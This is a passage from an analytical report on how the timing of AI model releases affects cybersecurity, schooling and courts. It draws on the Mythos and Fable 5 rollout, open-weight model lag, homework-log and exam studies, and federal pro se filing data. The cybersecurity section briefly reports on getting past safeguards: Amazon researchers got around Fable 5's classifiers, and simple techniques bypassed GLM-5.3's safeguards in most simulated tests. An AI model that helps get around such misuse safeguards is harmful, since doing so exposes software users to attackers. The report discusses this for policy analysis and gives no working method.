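Anthropic reported that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's staff may also have searched harder or worked more efficiently the second time, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

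Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 6,202 possible flaws of high or critical severity. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were that serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75, or about one in seven. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to repair, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time, so a model that was better at finding flaws would only have added to their backlog.

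The security expert Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release details. He also rejects the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

The complaint about patches fits Anthropic's figures, although Anthropic says they date from early in the usual 90-day disclosure period and thinks it missed some repairs that maintainers made without a public notice. Schneier's claim about Mythos is harder to defend, because AISI, which tested the model independently, said it showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI's testing began.

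Weaker models could still do a lot of the defensive work. Anthropic reported that businesses had used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already generally available, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were faster than the open-source maintainers largely because they were fixing their own code. Some of the flaws that Glasswing's partners found would therefore have been found without early access to Mythos, but nobody knows how many. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without early access suggests that it helped, though Mosk counted disclosed flaws rather than protected systems.

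A patch protects users only after they install it. Administrators often test updates first, because a faulty one can be very disruptive. Ee and Kraprayoon cite a CrowdStrike update that caused chaos at airports in 2024. But waiting gives attackers time to work backwards from the published patch to the flaw it fixes. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 report that an open-weight model could exploit flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had published the patches but before users received them.

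### The general release of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released a model of this class to the public on 9 June 2026, nine weeks after it announced Project Glasswing. It launched the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for everyone and as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for Glasswing partners.

Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect potential misuse. When they flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into another model, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic also began keeping records of all traffic for 30 days to help detect attacks. An outside bug bounty found no universal way around the safeguards in over 1,000 hours of testing, although AISI made some progress towards one.

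The public therefore waited nine weeks for most of its abilities, while Anthropic continued to restrict the model's hacking skills. In October, Anthropic replaced Glasswing's original arrangement, which began as a head start for defenders, with a lasting system of three access tiers for verified security professionals.

Institutions outside the project had almost no notice of the June release. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it hadn't yet developed the safeguards it needed for general access, and a week later it said they were ready. Making a release depend on safeguards may be sensible, but a school can't plan around a condition that only the developer can assess.

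The release was also short-lived. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either product. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards.

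Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. The suspension led Anthropic to train a better classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. In late June, the government let over 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to Fortune (2026), and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The suspension can't have deprived attackers of much if other models could do the same things, but defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks or more.

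### When substitutes for Mythos appeared

In April, the same month as the Glasswing announcement, AISI measured a similarly large jump in hacking ability for GPT-5.5, a closed competitor. But OpenAI could still refuse requests and ban users, so attackers couldn't necessarily use GPT-5.5 as a substitute for Mythos.

An open-weight substitute took about five months to appear. The Chinese developer Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 in August but delayed releasing the weights, citing safety. A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay. The weights were public by early September, after a delay of a few weeks at most.

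Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. In June, Anthropic had forecast that many companies would have such models in 6 to 12 months. One company had one in about three months, which doesn't contradict the forecast but was enough to end the defenders' exclusive lead.

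The consequences are still unclear. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Defenders may have used their five months well, attackers may need longer than a month, or investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker used.

### How long a lead lasts

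Researchers have measured the lag between closed and open-weight models in several ways. The table includes an estimate from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on how long people take to do the tasks that models can complete.

| Measurement | Ability compared | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
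| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different abilities. Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the opposite for GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 was released in June 2026, and CAISI judged that it matched a closed model from February 2026 in hacking and one from December 2025 overall. So it is unclear whether hacking skills spread to open models faster or more slowly than other skills.

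The measured lag of open models also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. This may be because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. If so, the public tests make open substitutes look closer than they are.

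Raschka measures the lag from the day a closed model reached a given score to the day an open-weight model with at least that score became available. The lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November, and it had grown to 93 by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. A single average does not show that the lag grows until a new open model suddenly shortens it.

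Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, so the time a developer holds a model privately isn't included. If competitors work independently, substitutes keep approaching during a hold and each week uses up a week of the developer's lead, but if competitors learn by copying a public model's answers, holding the model back delays them too. Anthropic evidently takes copying seriously, since Fable 5 has classifiers meant to prevent it. GLM-5.3's weights came out about five months after the Glasswing announcement but less than three months after Fable 5's release.

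For shorter tasks, there may be no lead. Mozilla, which supports open-source AI, says that either kind of model can handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Most homework and many simple court filings take far less time than that.

### Conditions that made a hold useful

Holding a model back was most useful when identifiable people had a job they could finish in the time available. Mozilla could search its own browser, fix what it found and send the result to its users. OpenAI's researchers could build a detector for GPT-2 in nine months. The public had no definite task during the GPT-2 hold beyond becoming more sceptical, which had no clear end point. Open-source maintainers had a clear task, but they received reports from Anthropic faster than they could deal with them.

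A developer that chooses who gets early access may favour its own customers or people unlikely to criticise it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose instead, partly so that auditors needn't fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing. Such a board could also admit exam boards or court administrators, whom a software company might not think of.

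Early access does little for even a well-chosen group if everyone else can use a close substitute. Mythos Preview was far enough ahead in April for early access to matter to defenders. The same nine-week hold delayed general release until after May final exams at many American universities, but students could already use Opus 4.7 and its competitors. Holding back one company's model protects an exam only if that model can answer questions that the others can't.

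## Education: study logs, test scores and surveys

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a week or two before end-of-term exams at many American universities. Schools had no notice. The chatbot was free and could answer most school-level questions in seconds, so students could use it on take-home papers that lecturers had already set.

Schools keep good records and follow a regular calendar, so they are a promising place to look for effects of release timing. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in most of the world on the same day, so researchers have had to compare students, tasks and regions instead of release dates.

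### Use follows the school year

Students' use of ChatGPT soon showed up in its traffic. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (Huntington-Klein, 2026) found that in 2023 and 2024, US ChatGPT activity was more than 50% higher in the months when nearly all schools are open than between mid-June and mid-August. The same seasonal pattern appears in data from Similarweb, which estimates website visits, and Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a term.

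The summer dip disappeared in 2025, probably because other uses of ChatGPT had grown, not because students had stopped using it. Huntington-Klein cites a study of ChatGPT messages in which personal use grew much faster than work-related use, so work and schoolwork together fell from 47% of activity to 27%. With that smaller share, even a large summer drop in homework would be hard to see in the total.

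Traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models, is a weak proxy for what students do. Most students use ChatGPT's own website or app, which doesn't go through OpenRouter. A widely shared chart showed OpenRouter traffic to OpenAI's models falling sharply in June 2025, just as American schools closed, and many people took this as a sign of how heavily students relied on ChatGPT. But visits to ChatGPT had no summer dip that year, and a few large customers switching to another company's model could produce the same fall on OpenRouter.

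The seasonal pattern suggests that a June model release comes when few students have homework, while a late November release comes when nearly all of them are at their busiest. According to the essay *the 50 percent problem*, OpenAI heavily promotes ChatGPT on American campuses during finals week, whereas Chinese companies disable their products during high-stakes exams.

### Study time on word problems

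Surveys have found little change in how often American high-school students say they cheat. That may be because students don't answer frankly. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those with clear signs of AI use denied it.

Rismanchian and colleagues studied students' behaviour instead. ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year, records how long each student spends on each problem. They analysed 3.2 million learning interactions from the third quarter of 2015 to the third quarter of 2025, in courses from Grade 5 to college algebra.

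The method compares time spent on two types of problem. A student can copy a word problem into a chatbot and paste back the answer within seconds. A graph problem is much harder to give to a chatbot, because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. A change that affected all maths students, such as the pandemic, should alter the time spent on both types. If students were using chatbots, time on word problems should fall relative to time on graph problems, starting only after chatbots became available.

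In the main model, the average logarithm of study time for a topic in a given quarter depends on the topic, the quarter, and a term β × (quarters since ChatGPT's release) that applies only to word problems. For college students, β is −0.0284, which means that study time on word problems fell 2.8% a quarter relative to other topics, compounding to 26.9% over eleven quarters.

| Students | Change in time on word problems relative to graph problems, after eleven quarters | 95% confidence interval |
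|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

The pattern by age fits AI use, since older students do more of their work alone and online. A second dataset makes it unlikely that students became more efficient at word problems for some other reason. More than 400 American colleges use an ALEKS test to place new students in maths courses, sometimes under supervision and sometimes not. In 12.2 million response times from that test, unsupervised students became 11.6% faster on word problems relative to graph problems, while supervised students didn't change. If students had become more efficient, they should have been faster under supervision too.

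Less study time isn't necessarily a loss, so Rismanchian and colleagues also looked at whether students still knew the material. One in every 30 questions on the placement test is an extra that ALEKS assigns at random, regardless of the student's previous answers. In supervised sessions, the odds of answering these questions correctly fell by 25% over eleven quarters for word problems relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would have answered a question correctly before, a fall of that size would bring the share down to about 53%.

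In unsupervised sessions, the odds rose by 85%. A change in the curriculum or the student population is unlikely to make students worse at word problems in a test centre but better at them at home.

The result about knowledge is much less certain than the result about time. It comes from only 6,698 answers to 66 questions, with a p-value of 0.037 and a confidence interval from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall. In one of two further checks, which randomly reshuffled the question labels, the p-value was 0.056. The placement test and the study logs also cover different students, so the data don't link a student's copied homework to that student's wrong answers. ALEKS doesn't record whether anyone used a chatbot. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, although a finding that students bypass the platform's exercises is unlikely to help sell it.

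### A gradual change

If the release date had been decisive, study time should have dropped at the end of 2022 and stayed at the new level. Rismanchian and colleagues tested a model with such a drop, and it fits the study times of both high-school and college students far worse than a gradual decline does. Under that model, study time would also have fallen by a total of only 10% for college students and 14% for high-school students.

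However, the decline looks gradual partly because the main model assumes that study time falls by the same percentage every quarter. The 26.9% is the model's estimate for the last quarter, not a direct measurement. Separate estimates for each quarter don't need this assumption, and they also show a gap that grows over time.

A curved model fits the study times even better. In that model, students spend slightly longer on word problems for most of the first year and then much less, with a 42% drop by the end in both high school and college. Rismanchian and colleagues don't trust the early part of the curve, because students were already taking longer on word problems relative to graph problems before ChatGPT, and they think the model partly carries this trend forward. An S-shaped curve, which rules out a rise at the start, gives a drop of 27% for college and 30% for high school. Whichever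 model is right, most of the change came well after the first two terms.

The starting date is also unclear. When the researchers assumed that the decline began in the third quarter of 2023 instead of the fourth quarter of 2022, the estimated fall for college students steepened to about 3.6% a quarter. Over the eight remaining quarters, that adds up to about 26%, almost the same total as with the earlier start. The logs are therefore consistent with a change that began either with ChatGPT's launch or the following autumn.

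The logs can't distinguish between two explanations for a gradual decline. Students may have taken a long time to discover ChatGPT and learn to use it for homework, in which case a later launch would mostly have delayed the decline. Or later models may have done much of the damage, because they made fewer mistakes in maths or could read a photographed worksheet. The date of the original launch would then matter even less, because the harm would depend on a series of releases over nearly three years.

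Newer models may also undermine the comparison. Rismanchian and colleagues warn that the boundary between the two types of problem is moving, because a chatbot that can see the screen and control a browser can solve graph problems too. A school that switched its homework to graph problems in 2023 might have to change it again after another release or two.

### Test scores by region

If students study less and remember less, their test scores should eventually fall. Huntington-Klein looked for this in American high schools by checking whether areas where more of the ChatGPT use was for education did worse on tests than their usual results would predict. Huntington-Klein measured that share by how much ChatGPT use fell in the summer, since an area with a steep drop in the holidays probably has many students using it for schoolwork.

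Such areas might also have recovered from the pandemic at a different speed. To check, Huntington-Klein ran the same analysis on pupils in grades 3 to 8, most of whom were too young to use ChatGPT much for schoolwork. A difference in their scores would suggest a cause other than ChatGPT. Their scores hardly differed, which supports the method.

Among high-school students the effect was also close to zero. Where the school-year rise in ChatGPT activity was 10 percentage points larger, the share of students who met the required standard was higher by less than 0.05 percentage points in maths and English and by about 0.13 in science. Chance could explain all three differences. Results for individual grades were sometimes statistically significant, but they were small, and some were positive while others were negative. There were too few state averages on the SAT and ACT, the American college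 entrance tests, to draw a conclusion.

This finding and the ALEKS result can both be right, although they seem to conflict, mainly because Huntington-Klein compares areas within the same year. If ChatGPT lowered scores equally everywhere, this method would show no effect. It can detect harm only to the extent that scores fell more in heavy-use areas than in light-use areas. The summer dip is also a rough measure, because it captures the share of ChatGPT use that is educational, not the amount, and it mixes college students with school pupils. Such errors tend to push an estimate towards zero.

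The studies also cover different periods. Huntington-Klein's main results stop in 2024 because there was no longer a summer dip to measure in 2025. In the main ALEKS model, high-school study time had fallen by about 18% by the second quarter of 2024, compared with about 11% in the curved model. Both estimated declines later grew much larger. Students may also make up for neglected homework by revising before an important test.

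The near-zero result, which Huntington-Klein reached despite expecting to find harm, is still useful evidence against the most alarming predictions. If ChatGPT had quickly ruined learning wherever students adopted it, the areas that used it most for school should have shown some sign of harm.

### Experiments with access

Randomised experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI harms learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with about 1,000 Turkish high-school students, some of whom had access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. Those students did 48% better on the practice problems, but when they then took an exam without GPT-4, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had access. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

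Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found instead that students learned more when they could use AI. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the laboratory sessions allowed AI and half prohibited it. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students from the AI sessions scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they still had about three quarters of that advantage.

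How students used the chatbot seems to explain much of the difference. In the American experiment, nearly half of the AI users mainly asked it to explain things, and their gains lasted. About a third had it do the work, and the improvement in their essays disappeared when they had to write without it. The students chose how to use AI, so the comparison between these groups is weaker evidence than the experiment's main result. They also knew a test was coming, earned more for doing well and had a supervisor in the room, which favoured learning more than the usual conditions of a teenager with several assignments due at once.

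Neither experiment varied the date of access, but the American result supports the earlier point that a delay also costs some learning.

### A large study in China

The longest record of individual students comes from a county in central China. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 for up to 30 months. The data include homework scores, the time each assignment took, and results from monthly closed-book exams and the entrance exams for high school and college. In June 2025 the students reported when they had first used generative AI, and about 80% had used it by then.

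Strömberg and colleagues tracked students before and after they started using AI and compared them with students who never used it. The two groups had almost identical results before the first group started. Afterwards, users' homework scores rose by 18% and their average time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45, but their monthly exam scores fell by 20% within about six months.

Scores on the entrance exams took longer to fall. Students who had used AI for at least two years scored 18% lower on the college entrance exam and 24% lower on the high-school one. These exams cover several years of material, so a student who started using AI five months before the exam had learned most of it without AI. Moving a release from just before such an exam to just after it would therefore do very little to protect scores. Students already can't use AI in the exam hall, and the damage comes from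 using it for homework in the preceding years.

Most of the loss occurred among students who seem to have handed over their homework to AI. After more than five months of use, 81% of AI users finished their assignments faster than the fastest non-users. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam results. Some readers have concluded that AI is harmless if students use it well. *The 50 percent problem* objects that this ignores the main finding, since most students spend less time on homework once they have AI. The disagreement is about how much schools can change students' habits, which the data can't settle.

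The size of the effect is a reason for caution, since a fall of 20% is 1.4 standard deviations here. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls this extraordinarily large for education research, and compares it with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations in a leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria. It adds that a family upheaval, such as parents leaving to work elsewhere, might both lead a student to use AI and lower the student's marks. Such upheavals can't be the whole explanation, because only five students who weren't using AI had a comparable fall over six months.

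The starting dates are another weakness because they come from students' memories, although teachers told students to check when they had registered their accounts. One group of early adopters reported starting in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. They may have used an earlier tool or misremembered. Either way, the results for the first year are less reliable than the later ones.

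The drop in exam scores after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025, and it shrank in the same way among the October 2022 group. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers may have been adapting. If so, two and a half years of adaptation removed about a third of the harm to each new user, while the number of users grew many times over.

Adoption sped up in September 2024 and again in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models. This is the closest the education data comes to showing an effect of a release. But the Chinese school year also begins in September, so some of the first increase would probably have happened anyway.

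### How slowly schools noticed

The Chinese data may also explain why schools were slow to react. Few students used AI at first, so the large individual losses lowered the county's average exam score by only 3.4% between September 2022 and June 2024. A year later the drop was 9.9%. A national average, or a comparison of American regions in 2023 and 2024, could easily miss a problem at the earlier stage.

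Teachers were unlikely to spot the loss either. Most see a student's marks in only one subject, where a fall of this size is fairly common. Such falls appeared in about 4% of the monthly records of students who weren't using AI. Worsening homework usually warns teachers that a student is struggling, but here the homework was improving. Closed-book exams revealed the loss only after several months.

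Noticing is the first step of the adaptation cycle, and American surveys give some idea of how long the other steps take. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) reports a RAND survey of 231 school districts in autumn 2023. By then 23% had trained teachers in generative AI, and only 5% had a policy on students' use of it. *More Teachers Than Ever Before Are Trained on AI* (Banerji, 2025) describes RAND's next survey, in which the share that had trained teachers was 48% in autumn 2024.

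In the first survey, 60% of districts planned to have trained teachers by the end of the 2023–24 school year. A few months after that year ended, only 48% had done so, which suggests that many plans slipped. In 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had provided training, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones.

Later surveys found similar delays in schools. Campos and Singleton (2026), in *AI Diffusion Gaps*, asked 1,254 principals to recall the previous several years. Teachers were using AI in about 20% of schools in June 2023 and 90% in June 2025, but staff had received training in only about 64% by then. A Gallup survey reported by Langreo (2026), in *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem*, found that 34% of teachers had no guidance on using AI in their work and another 48% had only informal guidance. Education Week (2025) separately surveyed teachers about their own training.

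| Date | Time since ChatGPT's launch | State of schools |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | About 1 year | 23% of districts had trained teachers (Diliberti and colleagues) |
| Autumn 2024 | About 2 years | 48% of districts had trained teachers (Banerji) |
| June 2025 | 2½ years | Staff in about 64% of schools had had some training (Campos and Singleton) |
| Autumn 2025 | Nearly 3 years | 50% of teachers had attended at least one session (Education Week) |
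| Winter 2025–26 | Just over 3 years | 58% of principals had no written AI policy (Campos and Singleton) |
| February–March 2026 | 3¼ years | 34% of teachers had no guidance (Langreo) |

These figures probably overstate how far schools had adapted to AI in homework. Nine of the 11 district leaders Diliberti and colleagues interviewed were putting more effort into helping teachers use AI than into rules for students. A teacher who has learned to write lesson plans with a chatbot may still assign the same essays as before. A single session also counts as training, and attendance was voluntary in 13 of the 14 districts RAND interviewed a year later.

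Some schools were also waiting for state guidance before writing an AI policy. Langreo quotes an assistant principal in Illinois whose district didn't want to write a policy that it might have to replace once the state's guidance came out. At least seven states now require districts to have an AI policy. Ohio set a deadline of 1 July 2026, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch.

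### Bans and new assessments

A school system can act much faster when it only has to block something. New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, about five weeks after the launch. In May, Chancellor David Banks reversed the decision and said that schools would explore the technology. All of this happened within six months, before most districts had trained anyone.

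The ban could do little about homework, because students could still use ChatGPT on their own phones and computers at home. It might have reduced copying in class, but it didn't change the assignments, and schools had no new form of assessment when it ended.

New York and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, returned to bans in September 2026. Education Week reported that New York's applies to elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. In the ALEKS logs, study time changed least among students of the ages New York's ban covers. That could be a reason to start with them, before habits form. In the Chinese county, monthly exam scores fell more among younger students who used AI (24% in lower secondary school) than among older ones (17% in upper secondary).

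Changing assessment takes longer, but the changes also last longer. In 2023, the University of Sydney set out a plan to divide its assessments into supervised tasks, where it can control the use of AI, and open tasks, where students may use it. The new rules took effect in stages during 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's launch. Results from the ALEKS placement tests suggest that supervision works. But supervision costs money, and Rismanchian and colleagues warn that requiring it everywhere would most burden the institutions with the fewest resources.

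### If ChatGPT had come out in June 2023

If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back for about six months and released it in June 2023, again without warning, students couldn't have used it on take-home exams in December 2022 or the following spring. The delay would have affected those exams, though probably only modestly, since few students had yet learned to rely on chatbots.

Schools would also have had the ten-week summer to prepare. New York took five weeks to introduce its first ban, so a district could have had a similar block or a basic rule on AI in place by September, and individual teachers could have moved some essays into class. Slower changes, such as teacher training, would have needed much more time. It took nearly two years for about half of districts to train any teachers. Even if they had used the whole summer, when most teachers are on holiday, districts would still have needed around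 20 more months from the start of term to reach that point.

A later release would mostly have delayed the effect on homework rather than prevented it. If study time had declined at the same rate from the new date, the fall for college students by the third quarter of 2025 would have been about 23% instead of 27%, and it would have reached 27% two quarters later. Students who left school or finished their maths courses in the spring of 2023 would have avoided the effect entirely, but the decline was mildest at that stage, whereas the worked example of the maths course assumed that losses are highest at the start.

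That estimate could be too high or too low. If better models caused most of the decline and arrived on the same dates as before, the difference by 2025 would be smaller than four percentage points. If ChatGPT's success made competitors hurry, a later launch might have delayed their models too, and schools would have gained more time. Someone else might have released a popular chatbot first.

Preparing schools could have made more difference than delaying the release, but an unannounced six-month delay would have given them no reason to prepare. GPT-3 had been open to anyone since November 2021, and even a year after ChatGPT's release only one district in twenty had a policy for students. A public warning in mid-2022 might have done more if exam boards and universities had been able to test the model on their own assignments. They could then have started moving marks from homework to supervised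 work a few months sooner. But many districts would probably have ignored the warning, given how far they fell behind their own plans once students had ChatGPT.

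## Courts: filing records and the pace of rule-making

People file lawsuits year-round, so no month is obviously good or bad for releasing a model that can write legal documents. Hearings have dates, but each case follows its own timetable, and someone has to read the parties' filings before deciding anything.

Courts also have few ways to absorb extra work. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) compares them with *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that temporarily stopped taking submissions in February 2023, when AI-written stories pushed submissions to five times the usual number. A federal court can't refuse new cases like this. It also can't hire more judges, because only Congress can create the posts, and Congress last increased their number substantially in 1990.

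### Cases filed without a lawyer

If AI has made lawsuits easier to bring, the effect should be clearest among pro se litigants, people who represent themselves. Lawyers could already write a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, but most other people would have struggled to write one.

Shah and Levy used administrative records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, starting in fiscal year 2005. They excluded cases brought by prisoners and organised mass litigation, such as thousands of claims over one product. They matched the remaining cases to 46 million docket entries, the items in a case's official log, such as motions, responses and orders.

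For nearly two decades, people without lawyers accounted for about 11% of these cases. The share reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025. The number of cases with lawyers stayed roughly flat.

| Period | Pro se share of cases | Pro se cases a year | Sampled complaints with likely AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | About 11% | 23,210 on average | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 11.4% | 27,370 | 1.0% |
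| 2024 | 14.5% | 31,478 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 16.8% | 41,490 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | – | – | 18.0% |

The last column comes from a separate test, in which Shah and Levy drew 200 complaints at random from each calendar year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, so false alarms can't explain the later rise. With 200 complaints a year, the 18% for early 2026 has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

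The sample includes complaints by both lawyers and self-represented litigants, but it underrepresents self-represented litigants because the public archive it comes from relies on uploads by lawyers, journalists and researchers. If self-represented litigants use AI more than lawyers do, the true share is higher than 18%. But the test doesn't show who wrote the flagged complaints.

### What the 158% figure measures

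Shah and Levy found that the number of docket entries per court that pro se cases generated in their first 180 days was 158% higher in the second quarter of 2025 than the average before ChatGPT. This figure is easy to mistake for growth in the number of lawsuits, in the paperwork of an average lawsuit or in the courts' total workload.

This figure is the product of growth in entries per case and growth in cases per court. Entries per pro se case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies that pro se cases per court rose by about 87%. The figure covers the latest available quarter and the 54 of 94 district courts with complete docket data, which handle about 80% of pro se cases. The average increase since ChatGPT's launch was lower, at 64%, because most of the growth came in 2025.

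Docket entries are a rough measure of work, since a one-line scheduling notice counts the same as a long motion. Cases with lawyers also produced 23% more entries each, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

So far the extra activity hasn't visibly slowed the courts. The share of pro se cases that ended within 180 days was about the same in fiscal years 2023 to 2025 as before the pandemic. Judges and clerks may be working harder, or the new cases may be easy to dispose of. The docket data can't yet separate these explanations.

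### A second study of the same records

Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* analysed about 2.8 million federal civil filings from fiscal 2008 to 2025. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer averaged 11.33% before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% after.

Cohen-Sasson's second figure is almost identical to Shah and Levy's 16.8%, partly by coincidence. It is an average over nearly three years, and the share was still rising at the end, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Shah and Levy's figure covers a single year and comes from different court statistics. They also used the database Cohen-Sasson relied on, where the share for fiscal 2025 was 19.9%. Because the two studies share so much data, their agreement shows that the rise appears under different methods, but it isn't independent confirmation.

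### Whether AI caused the rise

Shah and Levy had no comparison group. They could only compare the years after ChatGPT's release with the years before, so they don't claim to have measured the effect of AI.

The timing fits gradual adoption better than a response to a single release. ChatGPT came out two months into fiscal 2023 and GPT-4 about halfway through, yet the pro se share that year was slightly lower than the year before. Cohen-Sasson tested for an immediate jump at ChatGPT's launch and found an increase of 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance. The trend changed much more clearly, from a rise of less than 0.1 points a year before the launch to about 3 points a year afterwards. As with the homework logs, this could reflect later models or slow adoption of the first ones.

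The types of case also fit. Shah and Levy divided cases into simple and complex by how often people represented themselves before ChatGPT. The simple group includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, where much of the work is writing a clear account of the facts. The complex group includes patents and product liability. The pro se share rose sharply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex one. Cohen-Sasson similarly found an increase of 7.4 points in civil rights cases and 0.1 in intellectual property.

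Some other explanations fit the filing records less well. If lawyers had become less affordable, more defendants should also have gone without one, but the number of pro se defendants fell slightly while the number of pro se plaintiffs nearly doubled. The share of pro se litigants who got a court fee waived because they were poor also fell, from 42% to 36%. A local policy change can't be the main cause, because pro se filings in fiscal 2025 were above their previous peak in all but six states.

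Even so, AI probably doesn't explain the whole rise, partly because of the choice of baseline. In Cohen-Sasson's data, the pro se share was already 13.1% in the year before ChatGPT, well above the long-run average. In Shah and Levy's version of the same database, the share fell during the pandemic and had returned to its 2019 level by fiscal 2022.

The mix of cases changed as well. Going by the raw shares, the odds of a plaintiff having no lawyer rose 60% after ChatGPT's release. When Cohen-Sasson adjusted for district and case type, the increase was 36%. Much of the rise therefore came from growth in districts and case types where people already tended to represent themselves. AI might have contributed to that growth, but so might changes in federal policy or the economy.

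The text of the complaints also suggests that litigants are using AI. Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 pro se complaints in two categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases, for three signs of AI writing: unusually even sentence lengths, words that chatbots favour and a varied vocabulary. The share with strong signs rose by 9.8 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. Across all categories, average pro se filings per quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423, an increase equal to about 35% of the later filings. The rise in complaints with strong signs of AI writing is too small to account for all the additional filings. Some people may have asked a chatbot whether they had a case and then filled in the court's standard form themselves, which would leave little trace in the text.

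In Vermont, AI combined with other causes to increase pro se filings. The federal court there received about 45 pro se cases a year before 2022 and 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all of the increase came from immigrants asking the court to make the government decide their long-delayed applications. Online groups had shared instructions for filing in Vermont, a small court with a reputation for speed. AI made these suits cheap to file, and one widely read guide recommended having Microsoft's Copilot write the document and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. The court is so small that excluding it would lower the national share in fiscal 2024 by only about half a point.

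### What the new litigants gain

People with good claims benefit if they can now sue when they couldn't before, and Shah and Levy found little sign that the average case had become weaker. Among pro se cases that ended within 180 days, the share that judges dismissed rose from about 60% before ChatGPT to 63% after it, and the share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%. Because there were so many more cases, these quick settlements rose from about 390 to over 900 a quarter. Over 500 more people a quarter therefore probably got something, although the data don't show how much, and some defendants may have paid only to avoid the cost of a lawsuit.

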